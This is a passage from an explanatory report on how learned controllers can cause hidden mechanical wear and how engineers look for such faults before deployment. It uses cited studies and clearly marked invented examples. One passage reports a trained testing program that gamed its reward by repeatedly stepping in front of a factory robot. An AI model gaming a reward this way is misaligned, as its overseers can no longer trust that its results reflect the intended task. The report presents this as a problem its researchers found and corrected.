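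If every two commands cause one full load cycle in a part, 13,000 commands would cause 6,500 cycles. The invented pump shaft survived about three million cycles at a stress range of 80 MPa. To break it in 6,500 cycles, a controller would need a range of about 274 MPa, well above the interlock's trip level. A trial of this length therefore could not break that shaft without triggering the interlock. Resonance is an exception, because a few badly timed commands can set off many cycles of vibration. Researchers also repeat discharges, so a tokamak receives many more commands over its lifetime than the table shows for one test.

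A learned controller could wear out a machine over several years without anyone connecting the damage to the controller. If a compressor seizes in its fifth year, a technician who finds a worn bearing may reasonably blame age or poor lubrication. To show that the controller was responsible, an investigator would want a record of every start and a similar compressor that had run under the old program, but many owners probably have neither.

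Damage is harder to trace when no interlock trips. A trip usually leaves a log entry, and somebody has to find out why the machine stopped before restarting it. A compressor that starts too often leaves only ordinary operating data, which the owner may delete long before the bearing fails.

Even if an owner discovers the cause, the case may never become public. Official reporting systems mainly cover injuries and dangerous events, and replacing a gearbox early is usually neither. The owner and the supplier may settle the cost privately. News organisations are less likely to cover a valve that needs replacing after two years instead of ten than a robot that hits someone.

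Developers may also correct a problem during testing and write little about it. Degrave and colleagues mention the forces from TCV's coils in the caption of a supplementary figure, with no force measurements. Someone searching only accident reports would miss this case because there was no accident.

The absence of reported damage could also mean that the problem is rare when competent engineers are in charge. Luo and colleagues knew that frequent starts harm chillers and prevented them. Degrave and colleagues noticed the forces on their machine and changed the reward. Careful engineering and short trials would both result in few public reports of damage, so those reports alone are not enough to determine which matters more. A better test would be to run similar new machines under learned and conventional controllers for several years, count their starts, reversals and load cycles, and then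 take them apart to compare the wear.

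## Why does the behaviour show only when the controller is run?

Engineers can often read a conventional controller's program before running it and correct whatever would make it switch too often. This is quicker than running machines for several years to find out that the controller wears them out. With a learned controller, however, the usual view is that harmful behaviour shows only when the controller runs.

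### The case for running it

A reviewer can find the minimum-cycle timer, with its length in minutes, on one line of the old program in the invented building. A trained network has no such line. Even a small one, with 12 inputs, three layers of 64 units and three outputs, contains about 9,300 numbers, and each command depends on most of them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), calls such policies "well known for their lack of interpretability".

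A readable rule would not settle the matter either, because oscillation comes from the controller and the machine together. Take a controller that measures a temperature error x once a minute and commands a correction of exactly that size. If it acts on the latest measurement, the error is gone after one step. If the measurement is a minute old, the error follows

x_{t+1} = x_t − x_{t−1}

Starting from 1 °C, it runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats indefinitely. The rule is the same in both cases, so reading it would not show which machine will oscillate.

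The harmful conditions may also be rare. If they occur in one hour out of 1,000, engineers who test 100 randomly chosen hours will miss them about nine times out of ten. They would need to test about 3,000 hours for a 95% chance of seeing the conditions at least once. Damage also builds up slowly. An hour's test would use only about 0.01% of the hypothetical pump shaft's life, so an inspection afterwards would find nothing.

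### What reading can find

The word "only" is still too strong, because engineers can predict some of the behaviour without running the controller on the machine. The reward is usually a short formula, and anyone who checked the invented building's reward would see that it had no penalty for each start. Engineers can also calculate how sharply a policy's output changes around any recorded sensor reading, and use that to estimate how far sensor noise will move a valve.

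In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues even copied a policy into a form that people can read. The policy controlled a simulated cooling loop for a submarine reactor, in which eight heaters stood in for the reactor's power. The reward counted the heaters that were on and subtracted a penalty if the water got too hot. The researchers collected 6,000 of the policy's decisions and trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict them from the temperatures in the loop's two legs. A tree up to 11 questions deep agreed with the policy as much as 97% of the time.

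Reading the tree revealed an unwanted rule in the policy, which turned on every heater when one leg was much hotter than the other. Ordinary operation would not have revealed this, because the physics of the loop keeps the two temperatures close together. Montana and colleagues consider the rule arguably harmless for the same reason.

Wear is harder to predict from the tree. One of its branches turns heaters off when the water is hotter than 337.45 K, about 64 °C. How often the heaters switch depends on how quickly the water crosses that temperature in each direction. The tree does not contain that information, so somebody has to run the policy on the loop, or on a simulation of it, to count the switches. The researchers expected the policy to hold a steady temperature by varying the number of heaters, and the reward did not penalize switching them.

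### What a proof can establish

Mathematical verification analyses the controller and the machine together without running them. It can prove that a property holds for every run that starts within a given range, which no number of trials can do. One approach calculates reachable sets, which are all the states the machine could be in after each step. The exact sets are usually too hard to calculate, so the software calculates larger sets that are certain to contain them.

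For example, a water temperature may start up to 1 °C from its target. Suppose a verification program has shown that the network's correction always removes between 40% and 60% of the error, while disturbances can add up to 0.1 °C in either direction at each step. The largest possible error after one step is

0.6 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.7 °C

After two steps it is 0.52 °C, and it keeps shrinking towards 0.25 °C. The water therefore stays within 1 °C of its target as long as the disturbances stay within their range.

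A stability certificate avoids following the steps one by one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the usual kind, a Lyapunov function V. It works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x_t)

If κ is 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step and is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. The software checks this inequality over a whole region of states at once. If its estimate is too rough to show whether the inequality holds, it splits the region and checks the pieces, until it has proved the inequality, found a counterexample or run out of time.

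Neither kind of proof rules out wear. In the temperature example, if the disturbances alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 °C and the controller removes half of the error at each step, the error settles into alternating between about +0.067 and −0.067 °C. The correction then changes direction at every step. With one step a second, the valve reverses 86,400 times a day while the temperature stays well inside the proven range.

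Stability certificates can leave the same gap. For machines described in continuous time, Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the target, where the certificate's conditions are hard to meet. They prove that the machine enters this region and stays there, but not that it comes to rest. A valve could therefore hunt gently around its setpoint inside the region without contradicting the proof.

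### Whether a proof could cover wear

A proof covers only the property that someone specified. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested verification software on 12 standard problems, including a cruise control that must keep a car at least 10 metres, plus 1.4 seconds of travel, behind the car in front. Their program proved that it does, but the property would also hold if the controller alternated between accelerating and braking ten times a second.

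An engineer could include wear in the property by adding a variable that tracks the number of compressor starts or the distance a valve has travelled, but this makes the model larger and so harder to verify. The 12 problems had between 2 and 12 state variables and lasted between 10 and 50 control steps. The new program certified six of the eight problems whose properties were true, and calculated reachable sets for the four whose properties were false. None of the six programs in the comparison could settle the problem of a drone with 12 state variables, whose controller had three layers of 64 units. The drone may still have been safe, because an inconclusive result may only mean that the calculated sets were too large.

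Fifty steps would be enough to prove a limit on starts per hour if the controller sends one command every five minutes, because they cover more than four hours. But the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues controlled supplied 50 measurements rather than 12. For a valve that receives a command every second, 50 steps last less than a minute, and a year contains about 31.5 million. Engineers could prove a limit on the valve's travel in a single step and multiply it by 31.5 million to get a limit for the year, but this assumes the worst case at every step and would probably rule out good controllers along with bad ones.

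Larger networks make the calculation harder. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachable-set methods are limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, and that directly verifying motion planners with millions is intractable. It instead verifies a small controller that follows the planner's path. Akinwande and colleagues describe an earlier study of an emergency-braking system that works from images. The researchers in that study divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells, but could analyse at most three control steps (0.15 seconds) together and could neither prove 3,868 of the cells safe nor show them to be unsafe.

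Akinwande and colleagues could settle some of those cells without analysing the network, because the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked. A property is easiest to prove when the network cannot violate it, and the same reasoning works for wear. If a timer outside the network keeps starts at least 15 minutes apart, the compressor cannot start more than about four times an hour, whatever the policy commands.

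### The model behind the proof

A proof also covers only the machine that its equations describe. One problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is to prove that a controller stabilizes a drone moving in two dimensions. To make the problem suit the verification software, its designers replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof applies to the original equations only if somebody also bounds the difference between them and the network, and to a real drone only if the equations are accurate enough as well.

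A model's time step also limits which vibrations it can represent. Akinwande and colleagues converted their continuous-time problems into steps that were often 0.1 seconds long. A model with that step cannot represent a vibration faster than five cycles a second. The racing drone whose motors overheated oscillated at about 330 cycles a second, so a proof about such a model would not have covered that vibration.

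For large systems, engineers mostly run many simulated trials instead. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that industry widely uses such sampling because it scales, although it gives no formal guarantee. Simulated trials also rely on a model, as proofs do.

### What simulators leave out

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list many ways in which simulated robots differ from real ones. The reality gap, also called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how a machine behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in fact. Several of the differences on their list bear directly on wear:

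| Usual simplification | Real machine | What the simulator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parts are rigid | Shafts, arms and frames bend and twist | Resonance |
| Joints fit perfectly | Gears have backlash | Impacts when the motor reverses |
| Friction is absent or simple | A joint sticks, then moves suddenly | Jerking around a target |
| Motors respond at once | Motors, electronics and data lines add delay | Late corrections that feed an oscillation |
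| Commands reach the motor unchanged | Hidden filters and limits alter them | Instability, or commands that have no effect |
| Temperature is constant | Motors and batteries heat up | Overheating and loss of torque |
| The machine stays new | Parts wear and loosen | Vibration that begins after months of use |

These omissions have different consequences. A simulator that represents the motion correctly but has no fatigue model will show a valve or shaft oscillating, but the part will never accumulate damage or break. An engineer can fairly easily estimate the damage afterwards by saving the simulated loads and applying rainflow counting and Miner's rule.

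If the simulator leaves out the cause of the oscillation, the simulated run has no oscillation cycles to count. A simulator with a rigid shaft, for example, would miss the resonance that raised the invented shaft's stress range from 2 to 100 MPa. With m = 5, it would underestimate the damage per cycle by a factor of 50^5, or about 310 million.

A policy may also learn to exploit such errors, as the drone study suggested. If reversing a simulated gear causes no impact, training does not discourage it.

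More detail in the simulator is not always worthwhile, though, because it slows each trial and training needs a great many. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can succeed on a real machine without an exact simulator if it tolerates the differences. Engineers often encourage this tolerance through domain randomization, varying properties such as mass and friction at random during training. Randomization helps only with the properties they vary.

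### A robot that needed static friction

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found that they had left an important property, static friction, out of those they varied in training. Static friction holds a joint still until the torque is large enough to free it. They trained policies for Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot made by Lenovo, and at first varied only the usual properties, including the joints' inertia and damping and the strength of the motors. The real robot could walk backwards but fell when it tried to walk forwards.

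The researchers then measured static friction in the joints. In the motors that move the lower legs, it was 0.98% of the maximum torque, compared with 0.13% in the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. The main cause was the sealing rings that keep water out. Removing them cut the friction by 70%, but the team left them in because the robot had to be waterproof.

They compared three ways of training, first in a simulator other than the one used for training and then on the robot:

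| Training | In the other simulator | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random variations without static friction | Best performance of the three | Walked backwards, fell when walking forwards |
| A joint model learned from the robot's own data | Behaved abnormally, then failed | Walked forwards unsteadily, could not climb stairs |
| Random variations with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | Walked stably and climbed stairs |

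The policy that performed best in simulation was the worst on the robot. The policy in the bottom row jittered in simulation but walked stably on the hardware, so the jitter was largely a false alarm. An engineer relying on the second simulator would have rejected the policy that worked best on the robot and installed one that fell over.

When Hu and colleagues included the measured joint friction from the start of training, the simulated robot learned to stand still, probably because friction cancelled the small, random movements that training begins with. When they added friction gradually to a policy that could already walk, the real robot jittered so severely that it could hardly stand. They succeeded by drawing the friction at random between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, so that some of the simulated joints moved almost freely.

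The study is good evidence that a small omission can decide whether a policy works on a real machine, but it is weaker evidence about wear, because the researchers judged how well the robot walked and did not report motor temperatures or gear damage. Their model also treated friction as equally strong whether a joint was moving or at rest, although it is usually stronger at rest. They expect the wide range of friction to help the policy cope as the joints wear, but they could not test this.

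In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues tried the reverse approach and made the real motors behave like simulated ones. They gave each joint a fast conventional controller that compensates for friction and other disturbances. This suits joints with high gear ratios, where friction and backlash are hardest to model. In a reaching task, the robot's hand strayed from the simulated path by 2.6 mm on average, compared with 37 mm under the motors' factory controller and 4.7 mm under a simple hand-tuned one.

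However, the hand's speed differed from the simulated speed by 0.10 metres a second, compared with 0.065 under the hand-tuned controller. Position accuracy alone is therefore not a good guide to how smoothly a joint moves. The method could also hide ageing, because as friction grows the added controller would push harder to produce the same movement, and the policy would receive no sign of the change.

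### A robot that learned to overshoot

A simulator can include the right effects but use the wrong values for them. The robotics company Menlo describes such a case, involving vibration, in the documentation for its humanoid robot Asimov. The company's own account includes no figures for the size or frequency of the vibration.

According to Menlo's *Deep Dive*, the robot vibrated when it started up under a policy trained in simulation. In such a robot, the policy sends each joint a target angle, and a simple controller in the joint turns it into a torque:

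torque = k_p × (target − angle) − k_d × speed

The gain k_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and k_d acts like a brake. For a joint with inertia I, the damping ratio is

ζ = k_d / (2 √(k_p I))

If a joint's damping ratio ζ is below 1, the joint is underdamped, so it swings past its target and back before it settles. Menlo traced the vibration to gains in the simulator that made the simulated joints underdamped. The joint controllers on the real robot worked properly.

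Menlo does not give the faulty gains, but its later values show how much the joint's motion depends on the damping gain, k_d. They include k_p = 65, k_d = 5 and, for the hip, an inertia of about 0.096. If these belong to the same joint, and the weight of the leg is ignored, the damping ratio ζ is almost exactly 1 and the joint does not overshoot. With a k_d of 1, ζ would be 0.2, and the joint would overshoot by about 53% and swing about four times a second.

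According to Menlo, the policy learned from these springy joints to behave like an underdamped controller. On the real robot, its corrections overshot, each overshoot led to a larger correction, and the oscillation sustained itself. The company says it confirmed this mathematically by comparing the policy's output with the response of an underdamped system, but it does not show the comparison.

Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* describes a second problem besides the gains, a fault in the timing of the data. The robot's computer requested the motors' positions in sequence, but the replies could arrive in a different order. The policy therefore received old or misplaced readings and overcorrected, as if the legs had really moved that way. The engineers changed the system to wait for the replies in the expected order.

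According to Menlo, correcting either the gains or the data order alone was not enough. This interaction makes such behaviour hard to find by inspection. The motors worked, the data line followed its own rules, and the policy behaved as it had been trained to, so an engineer who checked each separately could have approved all three. Before running the policy on the robot, Menlo now tests the control system with simulated motors that delay their replies at random, by about 0.4 to 2 milliseconds.

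Menlo noticed the vibration as soon as the robot started and reports no damage. If the same causes had produced a smaller vibration, the robot might have been able to walk while the vibration wore its gears for months.

### Where each fault can first show

Taken together, the evidence supports a rough order:

| Stage | Faults that can show |
|---|---|
| Analysis | A reward without a cost for wear, a missing limit on starts, a policy steep enough to amplify known sensor noise |
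| Simulation | Frequent cycling, commands that jump between limits, oscillation from effects that the simulator includes |
| Test rig | Oscillation from real friction, backlash, delay or disordered data, and rapid overheating |
| Service | Slow wear, changes as the machine ages, reactions to conditions that nobody tested |

Which problems show up at each stage depends on what engineers include in it. Static friction belonged in the test-rig row for Hu and colleagues until they measured it and added it to their simulator. Rigs leave things out too. For example, testing a motor on a bench will not show the resonance of a turbine blade it will later turn. Engineers can anticipate even slow wear if they know the load on a part and how many cycles it can survive.

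Ageing and unforeseen conditions therefore show only when the controller runs on the real machine. But anyone could have found the fault in the invented building beforehand, either by reading the reward, which had no penalty for starts, or by simulating one day of mild weather, which would have shown 144 starts.

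## How do engineers search for it before deployment?

Simulating a mild day helps only if engineers know to choose one and to count how often the equipment starts. Engineers who do not know which conditions matter often choose them at random and run as many trials as they can.

### What random trials can show

Suppose a learned controller passes 300 independent random trials. If p is its true chance of failing a trial, the chance of 300 passes in a row is

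(1 − p)^300

A controller that fails in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. After 300 trials with no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the controller fails in no more than about 1% of trials. If each trial is a day of operation, that could still mean failures on three or four days a year. After n trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

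The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the machine will operate in. Three hundred simulated days drawn from the same July provide almost no evidence about how the machine will behave in April.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) measures how hard a fault is to find by the percentage of random simulated runs that expose it. By that measure, the cycling in the invented building would be easy to find. If one day in ten is mild, 30 random days will include at least one mild day about 96% of the time, so random trials would probably have exposed the cycling if engineers had counted starts. Random trials are much less likely to expose a fault that needs a rare combination of conditions, such as a drifting sensor during a sudden change in load. David Eklund, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, warns that neural networks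 can misbehave in situations that are very hard to find by hand or with random tests.

### Falsification

Falsification is a guided search for a run that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers first write the requirement in a form that a computer can check, usually signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about values that change over time. To limit how far a valve command may change from one step to the next, they could write

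G_[0,T] ( |u_t − u_{t−1}| ≤ L )

Here u_t is the command at step t, L is the largest permitted change, and G_[0,T] means "at every step from 0 to T".

A plain check of this formula gives a pass or a fail. To guide a search, a program also needs to know how near a run came to failing, so it computes a robustness score, ρ. For this requirement, ρ is the smallest value of the limit minus the change anywhere in the run:

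ρ = min_t ( L − |u_t − u_{t−1}| )

A positive score means that the run met the requirement, and a negative score means that it broke it. With a limit of 5 percentage points, two short runs might score as follows:

| | Valve commands (% open) | Changes | Limit minus change | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 40, 42, 41, 45, 43 | 2, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 3 | 1 |
| Run B | 40, 43, 37, 42, 41 | 3, 6, 5, 1 | 2, −1, 0, 4 | −1 |

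The search then repeats four steps:

1. The program describes a disturbance with a few numbers, such as the outdoor temperature at seven times of day, and joins them up into a continuous curve.
2. It simulates the controller and the plant under that disturbance and computes ρ.
3. If ρ is negative, it reports the disturbance as a counterexample and stops.
4. Otherwise it uses the scores so far to choose new numbers, and continues until it has used up its budget of simulations.

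*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search can vary the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards scores +0.42, which is a pass. Full throttle throughout scores −0.21, which is a counterexample because the car exceeds the limit. A pass-or-fail check would not have shown that the first run came within half a unit of the limit.

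Because the score depends on minima and maxima, it can change abruptly as the disturbance changes. Most search programs therefore use methods that need only the scores, not their slopes. These methods can still get stuck before finding a failure, so a search that finds nothing does not prove the controller is safe.

The score records only the worst step in a run, so it can miss wear from many small movements. A run with the commands 40, 44, 40, 44, 40 has a robustness of 1, the same as run A, but it moves the valve by 16 points instead of 9 and reverses at every step. To find a controller that makes too many small movements, engineers would have to score a total, such as an allowance for the valve's travel in an hour minus its travel in the run. A limit on compressor starts is harder to search with because the count changes only in whole numbers. Many different disturbances then get the same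 score, which gives the optimiser no information about which of them brings the controller closer to an extra start.

### How well the search works

Researchers have compared falsification programs since 2017 in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the competition scores programs on how often they find a counterexample and how many simulations they need. In 2019 the most successful program needed only one simulation for some problems, but only after training. The survey suggests comparing running times as well.

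*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018), an early paper, also applied the method to a learned controller, a neural network running a simulated steam condenser. The search varied the steam flow and lowered the robustness from about 0.206 to 0.0003. The paper calls the result a falsifying run, but the robustness was still positive, which under the usual convention means that the controller met the requirement, though barely.

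Newer programs need fewer simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose each disturbance based on the names of the inputs and outputs and the results so far. On 14 of 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, this method needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. On six, it typically found a counterexample at the first attempt, which a purely numerical search could hardly do without earlier results. The names probably help, since a model given "throttle" and "speed" can infer that full throttle is worth trying. But the competition's problems are public, so the model's training data may have included some of them, and finding counterexamples for an unfamiliar plant could be harder.

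*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) describes another way to run fewer simulations. A program learns an approximate model of the system from earlier runs, converts the model into ordinary equations, and calculates the disturbance that should lower the robustness most. It then tries that disturbance on the original system. If the system still meets the requirement, the program adds the run to its data and improves the model. Kötz and colleagues report needing orders of magnitude fewer experiments than searches that do not model the system. This could make it practical to search on a physical test rig, where every experiment takes time and wears the equipment.

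### The likeliest route to failure

A falsification program may return a disturbance that will never occur, such as a sensor error that jumps to its maximum at exactly the wrong moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable disturbance that leads to failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a reinforcement learning problem, in which one program chooses disturbances step by step while a simulator reports whether the system under test has failed. An early application tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system by looking for the most likely flight paths that ended in a collision.

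If the disturbances x_1, x_2, … at successive steps are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of their separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x_1) + log p(x_2) + …

The testing program receives this sum as its reward, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. It therefore learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as ordinary as possible.

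Suppose a thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and two sequences of four errors both make the controller oscillate. The first has one error of 4σ and three of zero, and the second has four errors of 1σ. An error of kσ lowers a sequence's log-likelihood by k²/2, so the total reduction is 8 for the first sequence and 2 for the second. The second is therefore e^6 (about 400) times as likely, and adaptive stress testing would report it first.

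Searching for likely sequences of disturbances suits wear well. A storm that occurs once in 50 years might break a machine, but wear usually comes from ordinary conditions that return every week. Thousands of other sequences may lead to the same failure, so the likelihood of one sequence is not the total probability of failure. The method also needs a realistic estimate of how likely each disturbance is, which engineers may not have for a new plant.

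### A learned program as the tester

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) describes using reinforcement learning to test a mobile robot that carries parts through a car factory. In the simulator, a trained program steered a virtual worker, choosing a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres a second and a rate of turning, and earned reward for dangerous encounters with the robot. The robot itself had a conventional controller, with a laser scanner as a backup that stopped it when something came too close.

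The researchers combined three starting positions with three scanner settings to make nine setups. In each setup they tested three ways of steering the worker and ran each test three times, for a total of 81 runs of up to 20,000 walks each. One trained tester caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, and another did so in 19. The better tester had a smaller advantage in the number of different kinds of collision, finding more than random walking in four of the nine setups and fewer in one. Much of its larger total came from repeating collisions it had already found.

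The weaker tester had also learned to exploit its reward. It received a small reward for every step in which the virtual worker was near the moving robot, and between 100 and 200 for a collision, which ended the walk. A step half a metre from the robot gave about 0.6, so about 165 such steps gave as much reward as a minor collision, ignoring the discount on later rewards. The worker stepped in front of the robot until the scanner stopped it, stepped aside to let the robot restart, and repeated this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each walk.

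They were right to do so because they were looking for collisions. But an engineer concerned about the robot's brakes and gears would want to find this behaviour, in which individually harmless stops and starts add up. A reward that accumulates is better for finding wear, because a reward for the single worst moment could hide the problem.

Other testing programs have exposed weaknesses in learned controllers. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that turned two simulated wind turbines slightly away from the wind, so that the front turbine's wake would miss the one behind. The controller had trained with ordinary random sensor errors. A second trained program added false values to the sensor readings, within limits such as 10° for wind direction and 4 metres a second for wind speed. Against the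 most effective testing program, the turbines produced 39% less power than if they had simply faced the wind.

In one run, the tester made the rear turbine's power reading fall to zero. This and its other false readings led the controller to request angles so extreme that the researchers judged "they would likely break the real machine". The tester was rewarded only for lost power, so it found the possible damage by accident. Quick and colleagues noticed it because they plotted the turbines' angles as well as their output. A controller trained against such testers still produced 7.9% more power than the simple strategy in its worst case. The researchers warn that repeating the training from different random starting points would almost certainly give different results.

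A trained tester sometimes finds only moderately worse behaviour than random testing does. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares random errors in an aircraft's simulated dynamics with errors chosen by a tester, using 1,000 trials of each. The largest distance from the planned path, averaged over the trials, rose from 6.50 metres with random errors to 8.02 metres with the tester's errors for the learned controller, and from 9.90 to 12.12 metres for the comparison controller. Both increases are a little over a fifth. In one example, the tester began to vary its errors back and forth as the aircraft came out of a turn. An engineer studying wear would need to know whether the control surfaces then moved back and forth too, which average path error does not show.

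### Finding failures with few simulations

A well-trained controller rarely fails, so finding its remaining failures takes a lot of testing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that many testing methods look for runs with a low reward. On the cart-pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so reward cannot guide the search. Such a search also cannot find wasted effort that does not lower the reward.

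Lin and colleagues instead start with the situations that look hardest, such as a pole that is already moving fast, and spread the remaining tests evenly over the untested conditions. This required less than half as much testing as random trials. However, the conditions that make the task hardest may not cause the most wear. In the invented building, the hardest days for cooling are the hottest, when the compressor runs almost continuously and starts least, so an engineer who began with those days would see the program at its best. The evenly spread tests would be more likely to find the cycling.

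*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. Its method trains a model on the log of the controller's own training, which engineers usually already have. The model predicts, step by step, what the controller will do, how its surroundings will respond, and whether the run will end in failure. It can generate thousands of predicted runs with little computation, and the researchers use the real simulator only for the runs that look most likely to fail.

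Xu and colleagues allowed each method in their comparison 50 tests in the simulator. They counted a failure only if its starting conditions did not match those of a failure in the training log, and they averaged the counts over ten repetitions. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many failures 50 random tests would find, based on how often the finished controllers failed when the researchers reran situations from the logs.

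| Simulated task | What counted as failure | Best result with DreamTest | Best competing model | Random tests (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | Collision, or failure to park | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | A fall | 21.5 | 17.6 | 3.3 |
| Driving by camera | Leaving the road | 12.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

For parking, Xu and colleagues also ran random tests, which found 0.5 failures on average. Guided search therefore helps most when failures are rare. In the driving task, where about one run in eight failed even without guidance, it found only about twice as many failures as random tests were estimated to find. On the humanoid, the guided search's advantage over the best competing method could be due to chance.

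Engineers have to repeat at least part of the search after each retraining, because a list of failures or a clean result applies only to the version they tested. When Xu and colleagues reran situations from the driving log with the finished controller, about 10% of the outcomes changed. Some earlier failures became successes, and a slightly larger number of successes became failures.

None of these failures was mechanical wear. DreamTest's model predicts every command, so an engineer could probably use it to look for runs with unusually large actuator travel, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

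### Testing the model inside a controller

Luo and colleagues could not search for failures in this way because they had no accurate simulator of their cooling plants, but their controller did contain a trained model. Every five minutes, the controller used this model to predict the energy use of up to 100,000 possible sets of commands, and usually chose the best one expected to respect the constraints. If the model was wrong about the effect of a command, the controller would choose badly.

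At first the model often ignored the commands entirely and made its predictions from the plant's current measurements. The average prediction error, the usual measure of quality, was still low because the old program had hardly varied its commands, so the records contained few cases in which ignoring them caused an error.

Some invented numbers show how small the effect can be. Suppose a model's predictions are typically wrong by 15 kW for reasons unrelated to the commands. A setpoint differs from its usual value in 2% of the records, and the difference changes the plant's power by 10 kW. A model that ignores the setpoint has a typical error of

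√(15² + 0.02 × 10²) ≈ 15.07 kW

instead of 15 kW. No one would reject a model for that, but the controller exists to find those 10 kW. If the model predicts nearly the same energy use for every command, tiny and meaningless differences decide which one the controller sends. The setpoints could then wander, and move valves and pumps, without saving anything.

Luo and colleagues exposed the fault with sensitivity tests. They changed only one command in a real record and compared the change in the prediction with the change they expected. In one test, they raised or lowered the chillers' setting of 42 °F (about 5.6 °C) by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked the predicted energy use. In another, they reduced the number of running chillers from two to one. The expected changes came from cooling engineers and careful comparison of past records, and eventually covered a few dozen relationships.

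The researchers averaged the errors on these tests into a single score and relied mainly on it to decide whether to install a new model. To improve the score, they cut the model's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different predictions different sets of inputs. They also trained only on records from the learned controller's own operation, although the old program had produced about ten times as many. Until then, the model had failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. They accepted that some of the changes increased the ordinary prediction error.

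The tests were valuable because they checked cause and effect, which an average error does not measure. But each test needed an expected answer, so the tests could only confirm relationships that engineers already understood. They also covered energy use and constrained measurements, so a model could pass all of them while the controller moved a valve far more than necessary.

### From test bench to plant

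Engineers next run physical tests, usually giving the controller power over the machine in stages. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect the real control computer, and sometimes a real valve or motor, to a simulator that runs in real time. The computer receives simulated sensor readings and sends commands as it would in the plant. This can reveal late or misordered data, like the fault in Menlo's humanoid robot, and commands that the real valve cannot follow. If the valve is on the bench, engineers can also measure its temperature and count its reversals. The plant is still simulated, so the test omits whatever the simulator leaves out.

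Engineers can then install the controller in the plant with its commands disconnected. It receives the real readings and records the commands it would have sent, while the old controller keeps running the plant. This can show how the new controller reacts to real sensor noise, missing readings and unusual weather, without risk to the machine. If the recorded valve command jumps up and down while the plant is steady, noise is the likely cause.

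A parallel run is poor at showing cycling because the new program's commands have no effect. In the invented building, the new program would command the compressor to stop after five minutes. The old program would keep it running, so the water would stay cold and the new program would continue to command a stop. The log would show one stop command instead of six starts an hour. Oscillations that depend on the machine's response to the controller would be missing for the same reason.

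These appear once the controller has some authority. One way to limit it is to let the learned command differ from the old one by no more than a set amount, δ:

u = u_old + clip(u_learned − u_old, −δ, δ)

The clip function keeps the learned controller's output within δ of the old controller's. Suppose the old controller holds a valve at 50%, and the learned one keeps switching between 0 and 100%. With δ at 2 points, the valve moves between 48 and 52%. It still reverses at every step, so engineers can easily see the pattern, but each movement is 25 times smaller. If the stress on a part is proportional to the movement and the fatigue exponent m is 5, each cycle does almost ten million times less fatigue damage.

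A compressor either starts or doesn't, so engineers can't limit its switching to a 4% change. They can instead limit the learned controller to one chiller, or to a few hours a day while someone watches. Limited authority can also hide problems, because if the limit δ keeps the machine close to where the old controller would have held it, the policy never reaches the states in which it would behave worst.

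With full authority, alternating days with the old controller give the fairest comparison, because both controllers meet similar weather. Luo and colleagues used this arrangement to measure energy, but it would work even better for counting starts. Suppose the old program averages 8 starts a day and the new one 12, and each varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4. After n days of each, the standard error of the difference is

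√(4²/n + 4²/n)

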